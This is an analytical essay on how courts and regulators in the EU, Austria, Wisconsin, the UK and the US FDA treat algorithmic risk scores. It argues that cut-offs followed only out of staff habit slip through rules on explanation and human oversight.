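In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract for 10 euros a month because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically as not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the company had rated her as not creditworthy in the profile behind the refusal.

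The Vienna court's expert thought CK needed at least her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check the company's answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated the same way in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides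 how much the person may see. Austria could not have a general rule that trade secrets override the right to an explanation.

An informal threshold makes it harder to explain what would have changed the result. Suppose a scoring company tells a woman who was refused a phone contract that her score was 57, and that three more years at her address would have raised it to 62. She doesn't know whether 62 would have got her the contract. If the phone operator has a written minimum of 60, someone can tell her. But if the operator's staff just tend to refuse people below about 60, the scoring company may not know this, and the staff may not have noticed it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself can count as the decision, so the scoring company might argue that it only has to explain how it arrived at 57. Neither judgment settles whether that would be enough.

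### Written warnings in Wisconsin

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS, the risk tool also used in Broward County, in sentencing. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included three COMPAS scores, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and all three showed a high risk. The judge told Loomis that his COMPAS assessment put him at "high risk to the community" and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

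Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he couldn't check a secret formula, because the score described a group instead of him, and because it took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The scores also can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and every report with COMPAS scores must include written warnings:

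- The company that makes the tool keeps the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

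The case gives reason to doubt that warnings work. Loomis's report already warned that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still argued that the scores should help determine the sentence, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, finding that the judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight". It relied partly on his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which may well be true but cannot be checked.

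The requirement for independent reasons is also weaker than it sounds. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and Loomis's report listed 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. A judge can cite a record like that and then cite the score as confirmation, even though the score is partly based on the same events. Most defendants with high scores will have a record that seems to justify the sentence without the score.

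Warnings that the tool may be inaccurate also give judges no way to tell how far to discount a score, such as whether to treat a 9 as an 8 or a 5. The share of Wisconsin defendants with a 9 who went on to reoffend would be more useful, but nobody could supply that figure without a validation study.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, and complained that the majority sometimes used the two terms interchangeably. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. This would require more of a judge than reading a standard page, although judges could develop stock phrases for it too. She also admitted that the Supreme Court itself had not understood how COMPAS worked, and criticized her colleagues for refusing to accept a brief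 from Northpointe, the tool's maker.

Warnings may still help a defense lawyer challenge a score, and may make a careful judge hesitate. Researchers could test their effect by comparing sentences given to defendants on either side of the boundary between 7 and 8, where COMPAS labels change from "medium" to "high". If the warnings work, any jump in sentences at that boundary should have shrunk after July 2016.

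The court in the SCHUFA case relied on how lenders generally treated low scores, while the Wisconsin court relied on one judge's account of one sentence he had imposed. Such an account would rarely reveal an informal threshold, even if the judge had one.

### Screens and overseers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what people who use an AI system must be able to understand and do. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and several used in policing, migration and the courts. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output, and to state their expected accuracy in the instructions. If the Act applied to a tool like ELITE, a buyer could ask how accurate a score of 77.25 is.

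Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

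These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Once these rules apply, they may do little about informal thresholds. A screener who investigates every report with a score of 7 or higher may know all about automation bias and have an override button that she never uses. Article 14 is mainly about giving her the ability to disagree, and her employer would have done that. The logs may not record what she decided. Even if they did, six months of logs would give an auditor only about seven reports per screener at each score, at the average pace of Allegheny County's regular screeners, which is far too few to find one person's cut-off.

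### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act permits most automated decisions as long as the organization tells people about them and lets them comment on the decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

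A clerk who signs whatever the software suggests should fail this test. Other cases are harder because "meaningful" could refer to a person's effort or to her effect on the decision. Suppose one loan officer spends ten minutes on every file and always ends up following the score, while another spends 30 seconds on each and departs from the score in one case out of 20. The Act doesn't specify whose involvement is more meaningful, although the government can make regulations about which kinds of cases qualify. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account, but they don't have to follow it.

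### Risk scores for doctors and nurses

If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers software that shows a risk score to be a medical device, the maker may need the agency's permission to sell it. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. One criterion is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, because the maker must not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

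According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the FDA's 2022 guidance said that software producing a risk score or probability did not qualify. The 2026 guidance, which is not legally binding, drops this statement. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that scores still aren't always acceptable, but the FDA gives examples where it intends to use "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not plan to enforce the rules for devices. One example is software that estimates a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic information. Cooley describes the January 6 version of the guidance, which the FDA replaced on January 29.

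The FDA is more cautious about urgent decisions, because a clinician may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical". But Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* cites one example that still counts as a device, software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The FDA would probably treat a score for a patient's chance of getting worse overnight the same way.

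This caution is sensible, since people with little time have more reason to rely on a number. However, the criterion depends on how the maker intends the software to be used, not on how staff use it on a ward. If nurses start calling a doctor only when the score is above 70, that habit alone doesn't make the software a device. And if the FDA doesn't enforce its rules for a less urgent prediction, it may never check whether a displayed risk of "9.8%" is precise enough to justify the decimal.

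### A cut-off that exists only in habit

These rules work best when a threshold is written down or when a person adds no judgment of their own to the score. The table compares how each rule, where it applies, would treat a written cut-off and an identical one that staff follow only out of habit.

| Rule | Written cut-off | Cut-off in habit only |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | The policy is strong proof that the score decides | Someone has to analyze decision records |
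| Loomis | A judge who imprisons people because of a score breaks the rule | A judge can usually cite other reasons |
| EU AI Act | Staff must still be able to override the score | Staff may be able to override it but never do |
| UK Act | A rule without exceptions suggests no meaningful involvement | The answer depends on what staff did with each file |
| FDA guidance | A cut-off in the maker's instructions is evidence of intended use | A ward's own habit doesn't change the maker's intention |

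Even perfect records might not be enough to show that a score counts as the decision under the GDPR. In the invented child protection office, a score of 7 made an investigation much more likely than a 6 did, but screeners chose not to investigate more than a quarter of the reports that scored 7. A court that required decisions to follow the score in "almost all cases" would find that the screeners were making the decisions themselves.

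The rules may also discourage agencies from disclosing their thresholds, because families could use a published threshold as evidence that decisions are automated. A cautious lawyer might advise an agency to say that staff consider every case as a whole, even if they nearly always act at a score of 7. Regulators could weaken this incentive by requiring every agency to report how often staff act at each score.
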